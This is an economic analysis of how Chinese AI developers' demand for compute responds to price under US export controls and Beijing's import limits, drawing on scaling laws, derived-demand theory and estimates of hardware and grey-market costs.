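# Price elasticity of demand for frontier AI compute in China

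## What the question asks, and who buys frontier compute in China

Developers build large AI models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Chinese companies may buy. Chinese developers can still get computing power, or compute, but it costs them more and is harder to find. How much that holds them back depends on the price elasticity of their demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity they buy when the price rises by one per cent.

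Suppose a developer plans a $100 million training run and the cost of computation doubles. With an elasticity of 0, it spends $200 million on the same run. With -0.5, it spends $141 million on a run 71% as large. With -1, it still spends $100 million, but on a run half as large. Below -1, the developer also cuts its spending, so with -1.5 it spends $71 million on a run about 35% as large. Because percentage changes compound over a price change this big, the run shrinks to 2 raised to the power of the elasticity, as a fraction of its planned size (for example, 2^-0.5 is about 0.71).

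Demand is inelastic when its elasticity lies between 0 and -1, which means a higher price raises total spending. Absorption means paying the higher cost out of a larger budget instead of buying less compute. It can be partial, as with the developer at -0.5, which spends another $41 million but still shrinks its run by 29%.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. In a training run, the developer passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A frontier run uses about as much compute as the largest run any developer has done at the time. Inference is running the trained model for users. The relevant price for both training and inference is the full cost per FLOP, which includes hardware, power, housing for the chips and idle time. A chip that sits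 idle half the time costs twice as much per useful calculation as the same chip running constantly.

Training and inference can often use the same chips, so a company short of compute can protect its largest training run by giving its users slower service, or keep service fast by shrinking the run. In the first case, its total chip purchases might fall by a third while its largest run stays the same size.

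The answer matters for US policy. Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Advisor, said in 2022 that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. He also described export controls, with the measures against Russia in mind, as a way to "impose costs on adversaries" and degrade their battlefield capabilities over time. Preserving a lead and imposing costs are different aims, and the elasticity affects which one the controls achieve. If Chinese demand for compute is inelastic, a cost increase leaves a developer with less money, but its best model is about as good as it would have been. If the elasticity is close to -1, the developer's spending hardly changes and its best model is worse. Losing money also has consequences, since it might have paid for researchers or smaller experiments, but these are slower and harder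 to see.

### Why rising spending settles little

Elasticity describes how buyers respond when only the price changes, which moves them along their demand curve. Other changes, such as more users, a rival's better model or an order from the government, shift the whole curve, so buyers want more compute at every price. Both happened at once after the controls tightened, so higher spending by Chinese companies doesn't show that their demand is inelastic.

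Suppose the cost per FLOP doubles in a year and the developer with the $100 million plan then spends $300 million. Its run is 1.5 times the size of the original one. If the developer would have wanted 1.5 times the compute at the old price, the higher price had no effect and its elasticity is 0. If it would have wanted three times the compute, the price rise cut its run in half and its elasticity is -1. The accounts are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what run the developer would have done at the old price, which nobody observes.

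A buyer may also be unable to get more compute at the going price because a government refuses a licence or holds the goods at the border. This is rationing, and it is common under both the US controls and Beijing's own import policy. A small purchase under rationing mostly reflects the limit, so it is weak evidence of how the buyer responds to price.

### Three groups of buyers

The platform companies are the large internet firms that develop models and own data centres: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. They buy chips and servers as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), which they can fund from the profits of businesses such as shopping, advertising and games, or by borrowing against those profits. They also rent computing capacity. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that Alibaba is one of the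 developers relying more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips.

Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax have no large internet business behind them. When one of these labs rents compute, the data centre's owner buys the hardware and recovers the cost through the rent, which the lab pays from investors' money and model revenue. Moonshot, the clearest case, rents the compute it trains on and goes to overseas providers first, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The article also cites a report that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Not every lab fits this pattern. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought its own chips, and both DeepSeek and Zhipu have been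 working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors.

State bodies and the state-owned telecoms operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) form the remaining group. They matter here mainly as owners of computing centres that others use, and less as developers of frontier models. The operators buy hardware from their own capital budgets, while local governments and state investment funds put public money into computing centres and chipmakers. For political reasons, a state owner can accept a poor return on a data centre for longer than a commercial owner would.

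More than one of these budgets can fund the same compute. A telecoms operator might buy the servers, an independent lab might rent them, and a city government might pay part of the lab's bill. If the cost of the servers doubles, the lab could see a much smaller increase, so its response to price would be a poor measure of how the whole chain responds. Analysts therefore have to establish who absorbs the cost before they estimate how much compute the lab gives up.

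### The US controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. At first, BIS decided which chips to restrict partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Chips that calculated quickly but had slower links could still be sold, and Nvidia designed some for the Chinese market.

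BIS closed the gap a year later. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the October 2023 rules replaced interconnect speed with performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Chinese chipmakers also need this memory, so the controls affected domestic substitutes as well as imports.

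In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The United States then loosened its policy for one generation of chip. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to US customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. The tariff is one of the few parts of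 the regime that works by raising the price, whereas the cap rations the quantity. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits throughout, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes.

Meanwhile many Chinese companies had stopped trying to import the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of advanced AI chip importers while data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting counted. BIS had earlier advised that a company providing computational capacity was not exporting anything to its customer. It now maintains that the 2023 wording covered these arrangements all along, and WilmerHale's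 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the earlier advice against that position. Either way, the companies involved acted for about three years as though renting was allowed.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The latest BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets the rental market. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS says it wants to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on US chips.

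The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. This measure combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, and that a data centre can become subject to the rule if it takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive.

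The 750-chip threshold is roughly a thirtieth of what a $100 million frontier run would use, assuming purely for illustration that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, $100 million pays for 50 million hours, or about 23,000 chips running continuously for ninety days. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rule, leaves open whether the count runs per customer or across all of a data centre's Chinese customers. On the more generous, per-customer reading, a developer could perhaps rent 700 chips in each of many unconnected places. That might be enough for inference, but it would do little for a single large training run, in which the chips have to exchange results constantly.

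Several other terms affect who pays and who goes without:

- BIS will review applications case by case. The rule is not an outright ban, and its bite depends on how many licences BIS grants.
- Data centres that already supply covered services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. This spares a part of the platform companies' business and does nothing for a lab that only trains models.
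- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", but it will probably set some of these companies back more than others, because they get their compute in different ways. Moonshot's next models may come out months late if it loses all its overseas providers, while developers that have already adapted their software to Huawei's chips have less to replace.

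### Beijing's limits, and the halt in Nvidia's sales

Washington and Beijing both restrict supply. Beijing wants its technology companies to depend less on American chips, and during 2026 it held back approval for large-scale imports of the H200, which the United States was by then willing to license. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

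Nvidia has since stopped these sales. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200. She said its forecasts included none, but gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

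The rental trade was probably much larger than the licensed trade in Hopper chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting to buy the same chips. Nvidia's lost sales are only a loose proxy for what Chinese firms were renting, but even the lower end of the Jefferies range is more than four times the annualised value of the licensed Hopper trade.

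The $2.4 billion is therefore a poor guide to Chinese demand. A platform company that had the cash and US approval, and was willing to pay the tariff, could still have its chips stuck in a Hong Kong warehouse, and offering Nvidia a higher price would not have released them.

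## How a developer sizes a training run when compute gets dearer

If a developer can still buy compute, the size of the training run it pays for depends on what it wants from the run. Four simple decision rules cover most of the possibilities, and each has its own elasticity. In the formulas below, C is the compute used in the run and p is the price per FLOP. The example is still the developer with a $100 million plan, but p has now doubled.

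### Four decision rules

Under a fixed budget, the board approves a sum B and the engineers buy as much compute as it covers. At a unit price p, they buy C = B/p, so the price elasticity is -1. This fairly describes a lab that has just raised money from investors and can't raise more for another year.

Alternatively, the developer might need a certain level of capability, such as a model as good as a rival's, and buy whatever compute that takes. C then doesn't depend on p, so the elasticity is 0 and the bill rises to $200 million. But if the developer can find only $150 million, it can do a run 75% of the planned size and miss the target, wait, or give up. So demand doesn't respond to price until the bill exceeds the developer's budget, and then it may collapse.

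A commercial developer would compare the cost of the run with what it earns. Suppose the run is worth A·C^θ, where C is the amount of compute, A is a constant and θ is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of compute adds value, but less than the one before. If compute costs p per unit, the developer maximises A·C^θ - pC by adding compute until the last unit is worth what it costs, or θA·C^(θ-1) = p. Solving for C gives (θA/p)^(1/(1-θ)), so the elasticity is -1/(1-θ), which is always below -1. With θ = 0.3 it is about -1.43, and the developer cuts its run to 37% of the planned size and its spending to $74 million. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of firms that use AI models in their products, has an exponent of the same form in its formula for how much compute such a firm buys.

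The last rule uses a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to smaller training runs and then use to predict a larger model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, written here as L(C) = E + K·C^(-α), where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and the exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Frontier labs rely almost exclusively on power laws in compute to project the performance of their largest runs, according to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026).

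If the value of a run falls in proportion to its loss, and K is measured in dollars, the developer chooses compute C at price p to minimise K·C^(-α) + pC. The loss floor E drops out because it does not depend on spending. The total is lowest when αK·C^(-α-1) = p, which gives C = (αK/p)^(1/(1+α)) and a price elasticity of -1/(1+α). With α = 0.05, the elasticity is about -0.95.

| Decision rule | Elasticity | Run size after the price doubles | Spending |
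|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | -1 | 50% of plan | $100 million |
| Fixed capability target, while the money lasts | 0 | 100% of plan | $200 million |
| Maximum profit, θ = 0.3 | -1.43 | 37% of plan | $74 million |
| Value falls in proportion to loss, α = 0.05 | -0.95 | 52% of plan | $103 million |

### How large the exponents are

The value of 0.05 comes from a fairly consistent literature. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) surveyed published scaling laws in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* and found that nearly all the studies gave an exponent of about 0.05 when the fit had no floor. Fits with a floor usually give a higher number, because the exponent describes only the part of the loss that compute can remove. The 2022 Chinchilla study, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and data, gives 0.154 with a floor and about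 0.05 without one. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, revised the separate exponents for model size and data to 0.348 and 0.366, which combine into a compute exponent of about 0.18.

The loss floor, E, doesn't affect the developer's decision, so the right exponent is the one for loss above the floor. But nobody can observe the floor. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted the same runs with different limits on how high the floor could be, the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074. They also found that the sum of two power laws fitted better than a single one, and that the exponent for their larger runs was only about 0.03.

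This disagreement hardly affects the elasticity. An exponent of 0.03 gives -0.97 and one of 0.18 gives -0.85. When the price doubles, the developer's run shrinks to between 51% and 56% of its planned size, and its spending rises by 11% at most. The assumption that value falls in proportion to loss is much more doubtful than any of the exponents. A small fall in loss might enable a model to do a job it couldn't do before, and the customer's willingness to pay would then jump.

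### What it takes to get close to zero

If a developer weighs value against cost, its demand for compute is inelastic when each doubling of compute is worth less to it than the previous one. The developer adds compute until another 1% would add only as much value as it costs. Since that 1% costs 1% of what the developer is already spending, its total spending is proportional to the value of the last 1%. A price rise makes the run smaller, so the developer spends more than before only if an extra 1% is worth more on a small run than on a large one.

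If every doubling of compute is worth the same, the elasticity is exactly -1. In the profit example, each doubling is worth 23% more than the previous one, so spending falls when compute gets more expensive. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, each doubling is worth about 3% less than the previous one, so demand is slightly inelastic. For an elasticity of -0.5, each doubling would have to be worth half as much as the previous one. For -0.2, it would have to be worth a sixteenth as much, which requires an exponent of 4, more than twenty times the highest estimate above.

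Smooth scaling laws therefore can't produce an elasticity near zero by themselves. For that, a model's value has to jump at a threshold, or climb very steeply just below some target and then level off. This might happen in a market where customers pay only for the best model, or when a government wants a model that matches a foreign rival's.

Even then, the developer has to know how much compute the target requires. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a scaling law in the usual way to each of four published sets of training runs, then searched for other versions of the law that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, the compute needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times higher under the most pessimistic version than under the most optimistic.

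This uncertainty can undo the effect of a threshold. Suppose a developer cares only about reaching its target and believes the target lies within a 14-fold range of compute, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. Each doubling then adds the same chance of success, so by the test above the elasticity is -1, and the developer behaves as though it had a fixed budget, at least while its run stays within the range.

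Developers can sometimes predict much better than this. Ferbach and colleagues recount that OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If the range is narrow and the prize is large, the developer can buy enough compute for the top of the range, and its elasticity returns to 0. But a forecast of loss doesn't show whether the model will match a rival's on the tasks that customers or officials care about.

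### Compute as one input among several

So far we have assumed that the developer buys only the training run. But compute is one ingredient of an AI service, along with researchers, data and electricity, and demand for it depends on demand for the service, which economists call derived demand. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall used the example of a plasterers' strike. He asked when a shortage of plasterers would push their wages up sharply, which is much the same as asking when builders would keep hiring them at higher wages. This would happen if nothing could replace plaster, if people would pay much more for houses rather than go without, if plastering was a small part of the cost of a house, and if other building workers had to accept lower pay when less was being built.

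John Hicks later put these conditions, now known as the Hicks-Marshall rules, into a formula. Angrist's MIT lecture notes, *Labor Demand* (2024), give the elasticity of demand for an input as -(1-s)σ - sη, where s is the input's share of total cost, σ measures how easily firms can replace it with other inputs, and η is the price elasticity of demand for the final product, without its minus sign. The first term is the effect of switching to other inputs, and the second is the effect of selling less of the product. If compute is half of a developer's costs, σ is 0.2 and η is 0.5, the elasticity is -0.35.

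The formula assumes competitive firms and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Neither assumption holds for frontier development, so the results indicate the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

Compute as a whole has few close substitutes. Developers can spend more on better data or on researchers to find better algorithms, but these take time and may not work. They can also give a finished model more computing time per question, which can offset a smaller training budget in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. This gives a developer some freedom over the size of its largest run, but the chips used for inference have become more expensive too. Raising σ from 0.2 to 1 in the example changes the elasticity from -0.35 to -0.75. A single brand of chip is easier to replace than compute in general, so demand for Nvidia's products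 could be elastic even if demand for compute is not.

There is little evidence on final demand. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), an energy-modelling study, assumes elasticities between -0.2 and -0.7 for AI computing services, by analogy with other internet services. With compute still at half of costs and σ at 0.2, that range implies an elasticity for compute of between -0.2 and -0.45. An individual developer probably faces a much higher η, because its customers can switch to a rival. If costs rise for every Chinese developer, though, customers gain little by switching between them, and the lower figures become more relevant, especially if customers can't use a foreign model instead.

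Compute differs from plastering most in its share of total cost. Marshall could assume that a 50% rise in plasterers' wages would hardly affect the price of a house. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI chips are among the largest expenses in developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, so a 50% rise in their price would noticeably raise the cost of development. A large cost share usually makes demand more elastic, but Angrist points out that this holds only if η is greater than σ. In the original example, raising the share from 50% to 80% moves the elasticity from -0.35 to -0.44. If σ is 1, the same increase moves it from -0.75 to -0.60.

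A developer can use savings on other inputs, such as buildings, power and researchers, to pay for chips. A data centre without chips has few other uses, so its owner may accept a lower rent. Researchers with offers from other employers are less likely to take a pay cut. Savings on buildings and power make demand for compute somewhat less elastic, but suppliers will cut their prices only if they have no better-paying customers.

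### Better algorithms

A developer with a fixed capability target has no reason to cut its output, so η is zero and the formula reduces to -(1-s)σ. It can still use less raw compute if it finds another way to reach the target, most importantly a better algorithm.

Researchers express gains in training efficiency as a compute multiplier, which is the compute a standard method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same loss. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models with layers added partway through training. Their best design had a multiplier of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP, which is tiny by frontier standards.

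If the developer with the $100 million plan responds to the doubled price by finding an improvement of this size, it can reach its target with 65% of the planned compute, for $129 million instead of $200 million, plus the cost of the research. The model would be as good as planned, but an observer who sees only the chips would calculate an elasticity of -0.63 and conclude that the developer had lost a third of its run. With a multiplier of 2, the run would be half its planned size and spending would be unchanged, so an observer couldn't tell from the chip count and the accounts whether the developer had found a better algorithm or had simply bought less compute on a fixed budget.

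The effect of an improvement also depends on the developer. A developer with a fixed budget keeps the run the same size and gets a better model. A developer that maximises profit, with θ = 0.3, would buy 21% more compute in response to a multiplier of 1.55, because each chip now does more useful work.

Most algorithmic progress would have happened anyway, and only the extra progress that high prices cause counts as a response to price. Estimates of the background rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) lists published estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compared models that used similar amounts of compute, and its estimates of the yearly gain in capability varied 16-fold. At a factor of 2 a year,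 ordinary progress takes twelve months to make up for halving a run's compute, and at a factor of 6 it takes less than five. The developer then reaches the capability it had planned for, but its rivals will have advanced in the meantime.

Smaller runs may also gain less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scale: the move to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and Chinchilla's new balance between model size and data. The multiplier that Chen and colleagues measured also grew with scale, from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20. On that trend, halving a run's compute reduces the multiplier by less than 3%, which is too small to matter after one doubling of price but could matter to a developer with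 a tenth or a hundredth of its rivals' compute.

### From lost compute to lost months

The compute used in frontier training runs grows so quickly that a cut in size can also be expressed as a delay. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that this compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A developer that has kept pace with the frontier but must halve its run therefore trains at the size the frontier reached about five months earlier.

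A developer that shrinks a run to a fraction r of its planned size loses 12·ln(1/r)/ln(5) months. The profit-maximising developer, with its run at 37%, loses a little over seven months. A developer with an elasticity of -0.5 loses about two and a half, and one that pays the full $200 million loses none. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times for the yearly growth, so a developer that halves its run loses between 4.6 and 6 months.

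The developer may prefer to wait and do the run it originally planned. According to Epoch AI, frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. A developer whose budget and chip prices both follow those trends could afford the original run about five months late, so the same price increase could show up as either a smaller model or a later release.

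A developer with half the compute is five months behind in run size but probably less far behind in capability, because frontier models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, and every developer can use them, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, the developer would be only about three months behind in capability.

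A single doubling of the price puts a developer about five months behind its rivals in run size. As long as its budget grows as fast as theirs, that delay grows only if the price gap does. If a developer with a budget like its rivals' could buy nothing better than this year's chips at this year's prices, while its rivals' chips kept improving by 49% a year, it would fall about three more months behind every year.

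## How much more Chinese developers pay for a unit of compute

A developer's cost per FLOP is what its hardware costs it in a year, divided by the useful computation it gets from that hardware:

cost per FLOP = (H + W·T·e + F) / (S·u·T)

H is the yearly cost of the servers and the network that connects them, with the purchase price spread over their working life and interest added. W is the power they draw in kilowatts, T is the number of hours in the year and e is the price of a kilowatt-hour, so W·T·e is the yearly electricity bill. F is the yearly cost of housing and staff. S is the hardware's peak speed in FLOP per hour, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak that goes to useful work. Utilisation falls when chips sit idle, break down or wait for data.

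The baseline is an American developer that buys a server with eight B300 chips, the top model in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, puts the US price at about $550,000. Networking adds roughly $150,000, based on the cost shares in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's cost model of a large US data centre counts 24% of the price of servers and networking as a cost each year, so H, the annual hardware cost, is $168,000. Electricity adds about $9,000 a year, and housing the server and paying staff add about $22,000, for a total of just under $200,000. At an assumed utilisation of 35%, the server performs about 4 × 10^23 useful FLOP a year, or 2 × 10^18 per dollar. A developer with $100 million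 could therefore do a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Hardware makes up 84% of this total and electricity less than 5%, so the price and utilisation of the hardware matter far more than anything else.

### What is cheaper in China

Chinese developers pay less for the smaller components of compute cost. The rating agency Moody's found that facilities and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China than in the United States, and that land, construction and operations are also cheaper, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. In an index by the consulting firm Turner & Townsend, building a data centre in Shanghai cost $6.12 per watt in 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*). The same index gives $13.30 for Silicon Valley, according to Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes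 Global Infrastructure to Limits*.

Electricity is cheaper on average in China than in the United States, but the price depends heavily on the site. It costs 0.358 yuan (about 5 cents) per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab, a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia, and about 0.80 yuan (12 cents) in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report. The American average in Epoch AI's model is 8.3 cents, so electricity for a data centre costs more in Beijing than it typically does in the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that building in Ulanqab also costs about 20% less than in China's big cities.

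ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which compares 400-megawatt data centres in the two countries, assumes that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. It puts Chinese power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a Chinese developer could buy the B300 server at the American price, the server's yearly cost would fall to about $187,000 under these figures, a saving of 6%. A 10% higher server price would cancel that saving.

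### Older Nvidia chips

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (IFP, 2025) estimates that Chinese developers would pay 1.24 times as much as American ones for an equally fast training cluster if they could buy Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip with half the speed of the B300 for about half the price. The cluster would need twice as many chips and therefore twice the networking, along with 1.1 times the spending on servers and 0.8 times the energy. Servers account for 71% of the cost of the American cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so the multiplier is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24. The Trump administration refused to allow the sale, so this price is hypothetical.

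For the H200, which the administration did allow, IFP's multiplier is about 1.5. An H200 server has less than half the speed of a B300 server, so an equally fast cluster needs 2.25 times as many servers. Judging by US rental rates, H200 servers cost only 23% more per unit of speed. A little over half of the total premium comes from connecting so many of them. If Chinese buyers paid the full 25% tariff, the multiplier would be about 1.7.

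Both estimates leave out buildings, on which the Chinese developer saves money. The H200 estimate assumes that American labs train with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the B300 is three times as fast when it does. In late 2025, IFP's industry contacts knew of no lab that had taken advantage of this speed for training. If American labs learn to use it fully, the H200's multiplier rises to between four and five on IFP's figures, even if Chinese buyers pay the same prices.

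The H200 compares much better in inference, where memory speed usually matters more than peak calculating speed. IFP found it nearly as cost-effective as Blackwell for many inference workloads, though up to five times worse for some large models. A company with both chips would benefit from reserving its Blackwells for training.

### Domestic chips

Developers need two to four times the computing power to train their models on Chinese chips, according to Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, whom AFP cited in a January 2026 article in the Malay Mail. The effect on cost depends on the price of that computing power. If Su meant that developers get only a quarter to a half as much useful work from the same peak speed, each useful FLOP costs two to four times what they pay per FLOP of peak speed. If he was also allowing for the slower speed of each chip, the extra cost is smaller,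 because slower chips are usually cheaper.

As a starting point, ChinaTalk's comparison of two 400-megawatt sites puts the cost of a unit of compute in China at 1.3 times the American cost. The American site could hold 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks and would cost about $10.4 billion over three years. The Chinese site could hold 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, each with 384 Ascend chips, and would cost about $6.9 billion over the same period, but it would deliver only about half the computing speed.

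That multiplier is sensitive to the price of Nvidia's racks. ChinaTalk uses $2.6 million, while the brokerage Bernstein puts the compute hardware in each rack at $3.4 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's price would lower the multiplier to 1.1. IFP's estimates are less favourable to Huawei: the H200 offers 16% more speed per dollar than Huawei's Ascend 910C but only 70% as much as the B300, so peak speed costs about 1.7 times as much on the Ascend as on the B300.

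A Shanghai data centre costs less than half as much per megawatt as one in Silicon Valley, but when it houses Huawei's hardware, the building costs about as much per unit of compute. Huawei's CloudMatrix draws about 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack for nearly twice the computing speed, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis in VnEconomy's *Chìa khoá giúp Trung Quốc tối ưu "từng đồng vốn" AI*, so it needs more than twice the megawatts for the same computation.

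Neither hardware estimate accounts for Huawei's software, which IFP describes as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Multiplying ChinaTalk's 1.3 by the bottom of Su's range gives 2.6, and multiplying IFP's 1.7 by the top gives almost 7. The true figure could be below 2.6 if Su's range already reflects some of the hardware's weakness.

Huawei's prices have also risen. In March 2026 its new Ascend 950PR cost between 50,000 and 70,000 yuan, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Shortly before DeepSeek launched its V4 model, five people told The Information that the price had risen 20% within weeks, after Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of units. In September Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the more advanced 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months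 earlier. Cambricon had raised its prices too, and Reuters attributed these increases to the soaring cost of high-bandwidth memory.

The 950DT figures are quotes for a chip that Huawei did not plan to release until the fourth quarter, and the terms vary by contract. Hardware accounts for about 60% of the cost of ChinaTalk's Chinese site, so a 20% rise in the price of whole systems would raise the cost per FLOP by about 12%, and a 50% rise would raise it by about 30%.

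### Grey-market servers

Resellers in China also offer Nvidia servers that the United States has banned from export. In mid-2025 a server with eight B200 chips cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% more than in the United States. This figure comes from a Financial Times investigation, based partly on sales contracts and summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Late that year a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan, less than 20% above the US price. By April 2026 the price was 7 million yuan ($1 million), or 1.8 times the US price, after American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and supply had begun to shrink. Thubron cites a later price of more than 8 million yuan in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

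In November 2026, sellers in China were asking about $3 million for an Nvidia B300 server. UDN's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境* reports that one was listed for almost that much on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, and that the New York Times put this at about eight times the US price. A Washington Post reporter got quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives the markup as five to six times. The two accounts roughly agree on the Chinese price but differ on the US price. At $3 million, a markup of eight times implies a US price of around $375,000, while five to six times implies $500,000 to $600,000, which fits better with Reuters' figure of $550,000.

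All the November figures are asking prices. The New York Post could not verify the online listings, and some may be scams, according to World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. One broker followed a lead to Shenzhen and found 40 or 50 people waiting in a lobby for B300s, but everyone he asked was a middleman.

There is less evidence from actual deals, and most of it suggests a lower markup. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group made about $21 million by shipping 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers, or $284,000 a server. If the group paid $550,000 for each and had no other costs, it sold them at about 1.5 times the US price. Chinese financing records value up to 764 AI servers and modules at $270 million, or roughly $353,000 each, according to Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). But the records don't show which chips the servers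 contain, so the markup can't be calculated from them.

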